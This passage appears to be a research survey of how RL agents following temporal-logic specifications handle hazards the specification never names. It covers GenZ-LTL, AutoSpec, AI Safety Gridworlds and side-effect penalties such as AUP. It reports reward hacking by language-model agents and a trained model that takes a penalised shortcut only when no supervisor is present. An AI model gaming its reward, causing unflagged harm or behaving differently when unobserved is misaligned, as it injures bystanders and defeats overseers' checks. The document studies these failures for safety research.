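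*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lists of label sets with short logical conditions such as "a AND NOT c". Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) introduced the idea in a workshop paper of the same title, using a chess-like environment where many propositions can be true at once. After training on conditions that joined at most two propositions, the 2026 method, StructLTL, succeeded on 77% to 97% of runs in new tasks that joined three, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL.

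StructLTL needs to know in advance which label sets the environment can produce, and it uses this to shorten the conditions. In the source grid, where {goal, lava} never occurs, "goal AND NOT lava" could be shortened to "goal". The two are no longer equivalent in a grid where the goal is in lava. (This example is the report's own.) The solvent causes no such mismatch, because its label set, {}, is already among the known ones.

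### GenZ-LTL and its reduced observation

GenZ-LTL, the method of Guo and colleagues, works on one subgoal at a time. A subgoal is a pair (α⁺, A⁻), where α⁺ is a label set to reach and A⁻ is a collection of label sets to avoid. For the lava task, α⁺ is {goal} and A⁻ contains {lava} and {goal, lava}. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching α⁺. A separate safety signal h is 1 in states whose label set is in A⁻ and −1 in all others. Training treats h as a hard constraint, so wherever possible the agent must keep it from ever becoming positive, no matter how much reward it gives up.

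This works well for hazards named in the formula. On four long tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs and violated the formula in 1%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 87% and violated it in 3%. But the solvent tray has the label set {}, which is not in A⁻, so h is −1 there and the constraint treats the tray as safe.

The method also simplifies what the agent observes. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible label sets, and directly encoding a subgoal takes n + 2ⁿ bits, which is 6 bits for two propositions and 1,034 for ten. Guo and colleagues reason that for a given subgoal, the agent only needs to know which places to reach and which to avoid. They separate observations unrelated to the propositions, such as the robot's own motion, from the sensor channels for what each proposition describes. For example, one lidar channel might measure the distance to the nearest blue zone in each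 direction, and another the distance to the nearest green zone. GenZ-LTL keeps the channel for the place to reach, merges the channels for places to avoid by taking the shortest distance in each direction, and discards the other proposition channels. In LetterWorld, where the agent sees a map, each square is marked "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

As a result, the policy can handle propositions that were absent from its training. Guo and colleagues trained it in ZoneEnv with blue, green, magenta and yellow zones, then added up to six more colours. In one task, the robot had to avoid the red and cyan zones until it reached a blue one, then complete two more steps of the same kind.

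| Number of propositions | Success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The methods Guo and colleagues used for comparison fail even when a new colour merely replaces an old one, because they encode each proposition separately.

GenZ-LTL can avoid a red zone without having trained on red, but the experimenters gave red a proposition, correct labels, a lidar channel of the familiar type and a place in the formula. A designer who knew about the solvent could do the same, and the robot might then avoid the tray without retraining. The repair would take much less work, but the designer would still have to discover the solvent first. The new sensor channel would also have to resemble the existing ones. Some new propositions need another kind of observation, such as the agent's speed, and Guo and colleagues describe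 these as an open challenge.

The experiments did not include a danger that has no proposition, so the rest of this paragraph and the next are inferred from the method's design. On a map like LetterWorld's, the solvent square would be neither "reach" nor "avoid", so it would be labeled "neutral", like an empty square. In ZoneEnv, the solvent would have no lidar channel, so it would never appear in the observation. If the robot also had a camera whose images counted as unrelated to the propositions, the tray would still appear in the policy's input, but neither the reward nor h would depend on it.

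The map is the most troubling case, because the original map might show the solvent clearly and the reduction would remove it. Adding a penalty for solvent to the rewards would then not be enough, since the policy would still receive the same input for the tray as for an empty square. A self-driving car could have a similar problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that such a car could use image recognition to pick out the cars and pedestrians to avoid and the lane to stay in. A ladder lying in the lane is none of these, so the simplified image might leave it out.

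GenZ-LTL can handle a goal that is missing from a new layout. In one test, the robot could finish by reaching either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone, but the blue and green zones did not overlap. After a time limit, the robot switched to the magenta zone. It could do this because the expected label had not appeared, which showed that it had not reached its first goal. If the robot drives through an unnamed hazard, however, the labels contain no evidence of it. Guo and colleagues make the user responsible for designing the specification well, which would require the user to know the dangers of each new environment.

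### What the experiments measure

| Method | What is new at test time | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | Formulas; random layouts in two of the three environments | Success rate, steps to finish |
| GenZ-LTL | Formulas; random layouts; size and number of zones; up to six named colours | Success rate, violation rate, steps to finish |
| StructLTL | Formulas; random placement of zones or objects; new combinations of propositions | Success rate, violation rate, steps to finish |

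All three evaluations use LTL2Action as a baseline and score it in the same way. For tasks that never end, they count how often the agent completes the required cycle. A violation always means breaking the formula. None of the main results measure harm that the formula leaves out, so a high success rate in a random layout is evidence only that the policy can handle familiar, named things in new places.

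The warehouse that Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues built for StructLTL contains vases, which the robot can pick up and drop. If the robot damaged a vase on the way to delivering a crate, these measures would change only if the damage affected the task or one of its propositions.

One experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer. They replace the robot in ZoneEnv with a four-legged one, and a built-in rule outside the formula ends the episode if it falls headfirst. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs on four of the tasks, compared with 9% for DeepLTL. But someone knew about this danger and wrote the rule by hand. The results also do not include a separate rate for falls. On three longer tasks, DeepLTL had success and violation rates of 0.00, so those runs may have ended in falls or run out of time.

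An experimenter could easily test this directly by placing a red zone in ZoneEnv, giving it no proposition or sensor channel, and counting how often the robot enters it. If the policy senses only the named colours, the robot would enter the zone exactly as often as it would cross the same patch of bare floor. The test would be more informative if the policy could see the zone through a camera, because it might react to the unfamiliar sight in ways that its training did not determine. Lavaland, a set of gridworld experiments described in a later section, puts an agent in unfamiliar terrain but uses rewards instead of formulas.

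## When an agent ignores, prefers or avoids an unnamed hazard

A robot trained on F goal AND G NOT lava gets no reward for keeping out of the solvent, but this alone doesn't determine whether it drives through the tray. It can take the 6-step route through the solvent or the 10-step detour, and it will choose according to whatever differences between them affect its rewards. The routes can differ in length, in how close they come to lava, and in whether the solvent can stop the robot before it reaches the goal. (All calculations for this grid are original.)

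### When both routes are equally good

If moves never fail and the solvent doesn't affect the robot, both routes satisfy the formula with probability 1, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction is indifferent between them. Neither the injuries from the tray route nor the detour's four extra steps affect that probability.

Some learning methods are designed to produce this indifference to delay. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) proposes rewarding each visit to an accepting state of the automaton without discounting for the time between visits. Jackermeier and Abate point out that every policy that eventually reaches a required state then gets the same return, however many steps it takes.

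How an indifferent agent learns may determine which route it takes. If the robot explores by choosing among its four moves at random, it is 4⁴ = 256 times as likely to try a given 6-step route as a given 10-step one. The gap is narrower if the detour has several versions, but a robot that keeps to the first route that works will probably still go through the tray.

### When the agent prefers the tray

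Most agents are not indifferent to delay. The reward machine for this task gives 1 on arrival, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the returns are:

- Through the tray: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774
- Detour: 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.630

The agent now prefers the tray, even though both routes still satisfy the formula with certainty. A more patient agent would have the same preference, because the detour's return is γ⁴ times the short route's, and therefore lower for every γ below 1. A small penalty for each step has the same effect. Withholding the reward until a fixed final step, as Jothimurugan and colleagues do, would make the agent indifferent again but would not give it a reason to take the detour.

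A preference for the tray can also arise without discounting. Suppose the detour runs alongside lava and the robot has a 2% chance of slipping in. The detour then satisfies the formula with probability 0.98, and the route through the tray with probability 1. An agent that maximizes only the probability of satisfying the formula will drive through the solvent. Discounting widens the gap, giving 0.774 for the tray route and 0.98 × 0.630 ≈ 0.618 for the detour.

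In this case, the robot injures people because it is avoiding lava. Stricter rules about lava make this worse, because if the designer forbids any risk of touching it, the only route left is through the tray. Comparing the two policies by satisfaction rate during testing could also mislead the designer, since the harmful policy scores 100% and the other scores 98%.

### When the solvent can stop the robot

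Now suppose that solvent gets into the motors and stops the robot permanently with probability b. A stopped robot never reaches the goal, so its run violates the formula. The solvent is now a task-blocking hazard, meaning one that also lowers the agent's chance of completing its stated task. It is still unnamed, because a robot stuck in the tray has the label {}, the same label it would have on clean floor at that spot.

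The route through the tray now satisfies the formula with probability 1 − b. If the detour still has its 2% risk of lava, an undiscounted agent takes the detour once b exceeds 0.02. A discounted agent compares (1 − b) × 0.774 with 0.618, so it takes the detour only once b exceeds about 0.20. In general, the threshold is 1 − 0.98γ⁴:

| Discount factor γ | The agent takes the detour if b exceeds |
|---|---|
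| 1 (no discounting) | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 |

When the discount factor is 0.95 and b is between 0.02 and 0.20, the agent accepts a lower chance of satisfying the formula in order to finish sooner. A discounted agent can do the same in Jothimurugan and colleagues' example with the waiting state.

None of these thresholds depends on the injuries. If the fumes injure someone on every run but b is 0.01, the robot drives through the tray at every discount factor in the table. If the tray contains salt water, which hurts nobody but stops the robot half the time, the robot always goes around. If an engineer sealed the motors against solvent, b would fall to 0 and the robot would drive through the tray again.

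### Why training reveals some hazards and not others

The agent estimates a route's value from the returns of runs along it. When the solvent stops the robot, the run returns 0, so the estimated value of the route through the tray falls towards (1 − b) × 0.774. When the fumes injure a bystander, the run still returns 0.774, so the estimate doesn't change.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from the AI company DeepMind, describes this difference in general terms. An agent has an incentive to overcome obstacles to its reward, because doing so earns it more reward, but it has no comparable incentive to correct a faulty reward function. The paper therefore suggests that safety research should give higher priority to faults in the specification.

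Even a task-blocking hazard can do a lot of harm before the agent learns to avoid it. The robot can learn how often the solvent stops it only by driving through the tray. Distinguishing a 5% breakdown rate from a 2% risk of lava would take nearly 600 runs on each route, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Those runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real floor they would release fumes hundreds of times.

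An agent may also fail to learn to avoid a hazard. In one environment from "AI Safety Gridworlds", the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a reward of 50, but then 90% of its moves become random and it takes much longer to arrive. Leike and colleagues trained two versions of a learning algorithm called Rainbow. The version that learned the value of its actual behaviour, including the random moves, avoided the flask. The standard version drank the whisky because it learned the value of the best possible behaviour, which after drinking would still be to walk straight to the larger reward.

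Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on text versions of these environments. In one, the agent must reach a goal on an island without entering the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Each step gives a reward of −1, so ending the episode quickly in the water gave a better return than wandering for a long time. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal in one run, but not consistently.

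### AutoSpec and the trap in the nine rooms

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, a program that uses an agent's failures to repair its specification. The task must be written in SpectRL, a language for combining reach-and-avoid tasks. AutoSpec turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of states and whose edges are tasks of getting from one region to another without leaving a safe set. The lava task has one edge, from start to goal, and its safe set is everything except lava.

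A learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds with a probability below a threshold p, which the user chooses, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries four changes in order:

- SeqRefine reduces the target region to the part that runs actually reached. It also removes from the safe set the area that runs crossed just before they entered an unsafe region.
- AddRefine adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, splitting the edge into two easier tasks.
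- PastRefine reduces the starting region to the places from which runs succeeded.
- OrRefine adds a route to the target through other regions already in the graph.

After each change, AutoSpec trains a new policy, and it keeps the first change that brings the success probability above p.

In the paper's opening example, an agent on a floor of nine rooms must pass through a middle region to reach its goal. Part of this region is a trap with no way out, which the task description doesn't mark. Runs that enter the trap fail, so AutoSpec can separate the good starting points from the bad ones and cut the trap out of the region. If getting stuck counts as harm, the trap is an unnamed hazard, and AutoSpec excludes it without anyone having to know about it first.

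Ambadkar and colleagues also tested the changes separately, in environments that each had one kind of problem:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | SeqRefine | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous narrow passage | SeqRefine | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

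These improvements are large, but each environment suited the change it tested, so they don't indicate how often AutoSpec would help elsewhere. A harder test used 100 rooms with random doors and regions. Success rose from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, or to about 50% according to the appendix to the 2025 version of the paper. All the tests set p at 0.99, and none of these results reached it. The published algorithm keeps a change only if the result exceeds p, so the experiments must have kept partial improvements too.

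AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. In another 100-room task, it raised success from near 0% to about 60% with one learning algorithm. With a second algorithm, which divided its training among all the edges at once, the agent never completed some edges, so AutoSpec could not help.

### Why AutoSpec would miss the solvent

If the solvent never stops the robot, the policy that drives through the tray succeeds with probability 1. AutoSpec looks for changes only when the success probability is below the user's threshold p, which cannot be greater than 1, so the harmful policy never triggers a refinement.

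AutoSpec could exclude the tray, because it can draw new regions directly in the state space and isn't limited to formulas over {goal, lava}. But it chooses those regions by comparing successful runs with failed ones, and a run through the tray counts as a success, so the comparison gives no reason to exclude the tray.

AutoSpec could even make matters worse. The examples in this paragraph and the next follow from the published algorithm, but the experiments don't test them. Suppose a robot has learned to take the detour beside the lava, which succeeds with probability 0.98, and p is 0.99. AutoSpec examines the runs that ended in lava and removes the squares leading up to it from the safe set. If there is no wider way around, this closes the detour. The retrained robot goes through the tray and injures people on every run, though it injured nobody before. AutoSpec keeps the change because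 the robot now succeeds every time.

AddRefine has a similar problem. If the robot struggles to learn a route for some unrelated reason, AutoSpec places a waypoint at the middle of its successful runs. If the tray is there, the new specification would require the robot to enter the solvent. Even if the solvent did stop the robot, AutoSpec might not mark the tray as unsafe. SeqRefine removes areas from the safe set based only on runs that ended somewhere the task already forbids, and the task forbids lava but not the tray.

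Ambadkar and colleagues prove that AutoSpec is sound, meaning that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original one. The refined specification in the detour example meets this guarantee, because a run through the tray satisfies F goal AND G NOT lava. Soundness preserves only the requirements the designer wrote down, so it rules out lava but not solvent.

### The box in AI Safety Gridworlds

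Leike and colleagues had already built environments in which an agent could do harm without losing reward. Each has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want, including safety. Leike and colleagues call an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ. Their environments use plain rewards instead of formulas, but the solvent grid fits the scheme. Its R is the reward for reaching the goal without touching lava, and its R* would also include a penalty for injuries.

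In the environment for side effects, a box stands on the direct path to the goal. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. When it walks into the box, it pushes the box one square. R* also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, since the agent then can't put it back. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the scores for the two main routes:

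| Route | R | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down, into a corner | 45 | 35 |
| Go around and push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The agent gains 2 points by taking the direct route, while the designers lose 8. Without the penalty per step, both routes would earn a reward of 50 and the agent would be indifferent between them, like the undiscounted robot in the solvent grid.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high rewards and disregarded whether the box could be moved back, even though the agents observed the whole grid, including the box. The agents needed a good deal of tuning to maximise R at all. Better tuning would not have protected the box, because the way to get the highest possible R is to push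 it into the corner.

In the lava world, another of the environments, the danger is part of the reward. The agent learns to cross a bridge over lava, and in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower. Average returns in the test were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into a wall for the whole episode. These scores look far worse than 35 out of a possible 43, but the problem is easier to fix. Training that includes the new layout would penalise the agent for its mistakes, whereas more training with the box would only make an agent push it into the corner more reliably. Çağatan and Zhao's language models started with very poor scores in the lava world and improved steadily with training.

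### Is it fair to judge an agent by a hidden objective?

The agent did what it was rewarded for, and nothing in its experience could have taught it that the box mattered. Leike and colleagues accept that the specification problems can seem unfair and say the failures are not the agents' fault. They chose this design to show what faulty specifications look like in practice and what goes wrong when an agent maximises reward without restriction. They want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, because real objectives are likely to leave things out.

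The complaint is right about the limits of learning from rewards. If two target grids are identical except that the tray holds solvent in one and water in the other, every run earns the same reward in both. An agent that learns only from rewards therefore has no reason to treat them differently, and will either injure people in the first grid or take a pointless detour in the second. A better optimiser cannot solve this, because the agent needs another source of information. Leike and colleagues allow general rules, such as a preference for reversible actions, and advice from people. They exclude only methods that use the test's own hidden R*. The test is therefore fair as a test of agent design, even if it is unfair as a test of an algorithm that only maximises reward.

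Çağatan and Zhao's prompts gave language models the grid and the possible actions but no goal, so low scores might only have meant that the models didn't know the task. They checked this with a boat that is supposed to complete laps but can also earn rewards by moving back and forth over one square. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions were not the main cause of the failures. However, this evidence comes from one environment, and "complete laps" describes the hidden objective. The equivalent instruction for the solvent would be to keep out of the tray, which a designer who doesn't know about the solvent can't give.

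### Language models and the same box

The four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested in the box environment, without any training on it, did little better than the agents of 2017:

| Model | R | R* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao don't regard these differences as large. But the penalty for the box is at most 10 in any run, so an average of 6.4 means that even GPT-5-mini left the box where it could not be put back in at least 64% of its runs. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the figure is at least 95%. (This inference is original and assumes the penalties of the 2017 version.)

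Training on the visible reward, R, did not help in a similar environment. There, R subtracts 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, while R* always subtracts them. Before training, the models scored about equally poorly on R and R*. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on R and 25 on R*.

Gallego tests the same agents on a hazard that blocks the task and on one that the reward ignores. A language model plans its moves, sees the results of three episodes, and rewrites its list of rules before the next round. After three rounds with only the visible reward, models from Anthropic and Google had learned to walk around the whisky, typically scoring 44 on both R and R*. With the box, they still typically scored 45 on R and 35 on R*. One of their rules was never to move away from the goal.

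Gallego then added a one-bit warning that a step was dangerous, with no reason given. Within two rounds, both models now typically found the route that scores 43 on both measures. A single warning per episode also worked in a test with the Anthropic model. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the agents without the signal were told "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when they had pushed the box into a corner. A robot receives the same kind of false reassurance when all its harmful runs count as satisfying the formula.

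The warnings came from R*, so someone had to have already decided that the box's position mattered. They also had to be fairly accurate. When at least 10% of harmless steps triggered a false warning, the score on R* fell back to 35. Although the experiments did not test this, Gallego expects missed warnings to be more damaging than false ones, because an agent can notice that false warnings are inconsistent but gets no evidence when a warning is missing.

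## Side effects, and penalties that need no list of hazards

A designer who doesn't know about the solvent can't supply warnings like Gallego's. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build agents that leave their surroundings intact even when the designer has no complete list of what could go wrong. They usually call this the problem of side effects.

### What counts as a side effect

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that results from carrying out a plan and was not explicitly prescribed by the goal. This definition covers the injuries in the solvent grid, but it also covers the movement of a chair that the robot nudges aside. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that we should expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that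 may reflect what people want.

Side effects and harm from unnamed hazards overlap, but each can occur without the other:

| Case | Side effect? | Harm from an unnamed hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives through the tray and the fumes injure people | Yes | Yes |
| The robot nudges a chair aside | Yes | No, because nobody is harmed |
| The coffee robot breaks a decoration | Yes | No, because decorations have a proposition |
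| People breathe gas from a pipe that was leaking before the robot arrived | No | Yes |
| Solvent ruins the robot's own motors | Only if the state includes the motors | Yes |

The leaking pipe harms people whatever the robot does. A helpful robot might raise the alarm, but a robot that only avoids side effects has no reason to. Damage to the motors is a borderline case. The definition, read literally, covers it as a change to the state, but Klassen and colleagues are mainly concerned with how a plan affects others who share the environment.

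### Conditions that protect named facts

The earliest proposals still depended on a vocabulary. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered, then leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They propose two kinds of condition that a designer can add to any goal:

- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, no action may make it false.
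- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

The first kind takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over the second kind. An agent will therefore refuse an order rather than break a dont-disturb condition, but it will leave a drawer open if it can't carry out the order otherwise.

In one example, a user tells a software agent to free disk space, and a dont-disturb condition protects the statement "the file exists or is on backup tape". Deleting a file that has no backup would make that statement false. The planner detects the conflict by comparing the condition with the listed effects of the delete action. It can then add a step that copies the file to tape first, or look for another way to free space.

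A dont-disturb condition is better suited to reuse than G NOT injured. If someone in the target environment is already hurt when the robot arrives, G NOT injured is false from the first step and no behaviour can satisfy it. The corresponding dont-disturb condition forbids only new injuries. (This comparison is original.)

Both conditions need a predicate for injury, though, and the planner also needs an action description that lists injury as an effect of driving through solvent. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and that action descriptions list every change. A designer who doesn't know about the tray can't meet these assumptions. Weld and Etzioni also consider agents that prevent harm by others, such as a program that asks users to confirm that they want to delete all their files. They expect people to find this extremely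 annoying, and they warn that such an agent could spend all its time checking for danger instead of working.

### Plans that leave others free to act

Klassen and colleagues use a similar planner. It represents a state as a set of true propositions, which they call fluents, and each action adds some fluents and deletes others. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal while changing as few other fluents as possible.

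A side-effect penalty helps when the vocabulary includes a proposition for the harm but the formula doesn't use it. If "injured" is a fluent, the planner penalizes a plan that causes an injury even though nobody wrote a prohibition. But if the only fluents are the robot's position, "goal" and "lava", the tray route and the detour end with the same fluent values, so the planner ranks them equally. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need representations rich enough to tell, for example, whether a vase is broken. They also say that designers usually write planning domains for specific tasks and often leave out the symbols needed to describe side effects.

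Another weakness of counting fluents is that it treats all changes as equally important, so Klassen and colleagues define two further kinds of plan. In the paper's main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches and can clean up to three squares. Animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. A goal-preserving plan blocks as few of the animals' goals as possible. A policy-preserving plan blocks as few as possible of the ways they intend to reach those goals. If the raccoon can still get to the fountain but has to take a new route, the truck has preserved the raccoon's goal but not its policy.

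| Kind of plan | Fluents changed | Animal policies blocked (of 3) | Animal goals blocked (of 3) | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Policy-preserving | not given | 1 | not given | 6.5 |
| Goal-preserving | not given | not given | 1 | 38.0 |

The fluent-preserving plan changes four fewer fluents and still leaves every animal stuck. To find a goal-preserving plan, the software copies the state in which the truck has reached the factory, then searches for a way for each animal to reach its goal from that copy. It adds a penalty for every goal it skips, so the plan with the lowest total penalty blocks the fewest goals. Standard plans blocked goals in four of the other 11 test problems (three of the four were versions of the same problem), while goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in any of the 11.

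A goal-preserving planner can protect a beaver without a rule against oil, because it counts oil as harmful only when oil would stop an animal from reaching its goal. But someone still has to list the animals, their goals and their abilities, and the planner's model has to include the fact that oil keeps animals out of an area.

### Penalties for lost options

The simplest protection against side effects is to subtract β × d(s, s₀) from the reward, where d measures how far the current state s is from the initial state s₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive. The agent would resist changes it did not cause, and the result could depend heavily on how the designer represents states and measures distance.

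Later penalties measure what the agent can still do. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer put flowers in it.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state g, let n be the number of steps the agent needs to reach g from the current state, and n′ the number it needs from the baseline. If actions have certain outcomes, the penalty is β times the average over all g of

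max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ).

Suppose g is a state with the vase intact, three steps away in the baseline, and γ = 0.9. While the agent can still reach g in three steps, g adds nothing to the penalty. Once the vase breaks, g is out of reach, so γⁿ becomes 0 and g adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, …, which can be random. The agent never has to pursue them. For each one, it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best expected return it could get under Rᵢ if it started with action a in state s. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the modified reward as

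R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking the vase changes how well the agent could do under any auxiliary reward that depends on the vase. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as losing them.

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is a bonus for keeping options. In its basic form, it is

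β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and each task is to reach one particular state. Vᵢ(s) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state from s, or the average of this value if outcomes are uncertain. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

This bonus can give the agent a reason to meddle, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. If a person is about to eat some food, eating it will make every future task that involves the food impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To prevent this, they also run an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the current task, and give credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal. When outcomes are deterministic, Vᵢ becomes the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, and the incentives match those of relative reachability.

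None of these penalty formulas uses the labelling function. The future tasks are states of the environment, and the auxiliary rewards are functions of states or observations, so a vase that no proposition describes can still affect the penalty. However, the agent's representation of the state has to include the vase, because the penalty can't distinguish two states that look identical in that representation, just as a specification can't distinguish two runs with the same trace. Even so, a state usually contains far more information than a label set. The solvent grid has four possible label sets, while a simulator's state might record the tray, the air and every person in the building.

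### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in five small grids. In the first, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and interference means taking it off the belt. In the second, a vase stands on the shortest path. The third is Leike and colleagues' box environment. The last two have two or three coins to collect, with the same number of boxes in the way. The numbers below are average interferences or side effects per episode. "Reversibility" is a reward for being able to return to the initial state.

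| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes | 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward fails in the box environment because even the careful route leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the initial state. Since the agent loses that reward on either route, it has no reason to avoid pushing the box into the corner. The future-task agent pushes the box sideways, even though nobody told it that corners were bad, because some future tasks involve moving the box.

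The version in the last row uses a neural network to estimate the future-task values. Only this version could run with three boxes, and it still caused about one side effect per episode there. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β for each agent, choosing the highest value at which the agent could still do its task. A designer could do the same in a new environment without knowing the hazards, but would have to train the agent several times.

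### Tests in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used much larger environments from SafeLife, a set of tests by Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent sees a window of 25 × 25 cells and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns rewards for grey cells in marked areas in "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in "prune" tasks. The grids also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to the score.

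The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximise it. Finally, it trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

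| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn (yellow cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% |

Like the solvent, the green patterns are missing from the objective. AUP protected many of them, though never all, without any information about which cells mattered. A simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their initial colour, did better than AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still, where little changes unless the agent acts. In append-spawn, where the grid keeps changing by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually got no reward.

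The main comparison scored agents in the same eight grids they had trained on. A further test on append-still-easy varied the number of grids, up to a new one in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of grids, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. This result is encouraging for reuse, although the new grids contained the same kinds of cell as the old ones.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward is enough because destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable return for many rewards at once, but they don't know why four or eight did worse. When the penalty weight λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving altogether. *RLVP* (2026), which deals with penalties for rule-breaking actions, describes the same "inaction trap". There, a penalty with no reward for the outcome led to zero success on every random seed.

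### Why keeping options open might be right

Preserving the ability to pursue random goals seems an odd way to protect people. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a justification. They suppose that the designer can't state the true reward at first but will reveal it later, at a random time. Until then, the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. They prove that the best policy balances the average reward it collects before the correction against how well it can do afterwards, averaged over the same distribution. If the correction arrives with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent should maximise

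R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)],

with the discount factor reduced to (1 − p)γ. E[R(s)] is the average reward in state s over the distribution, and E[V*(s)] is the average of the best return available from s. When p is close to 0, the second term almost disappears, so an agent that nobody will ever correct has little reason to keep its options open.

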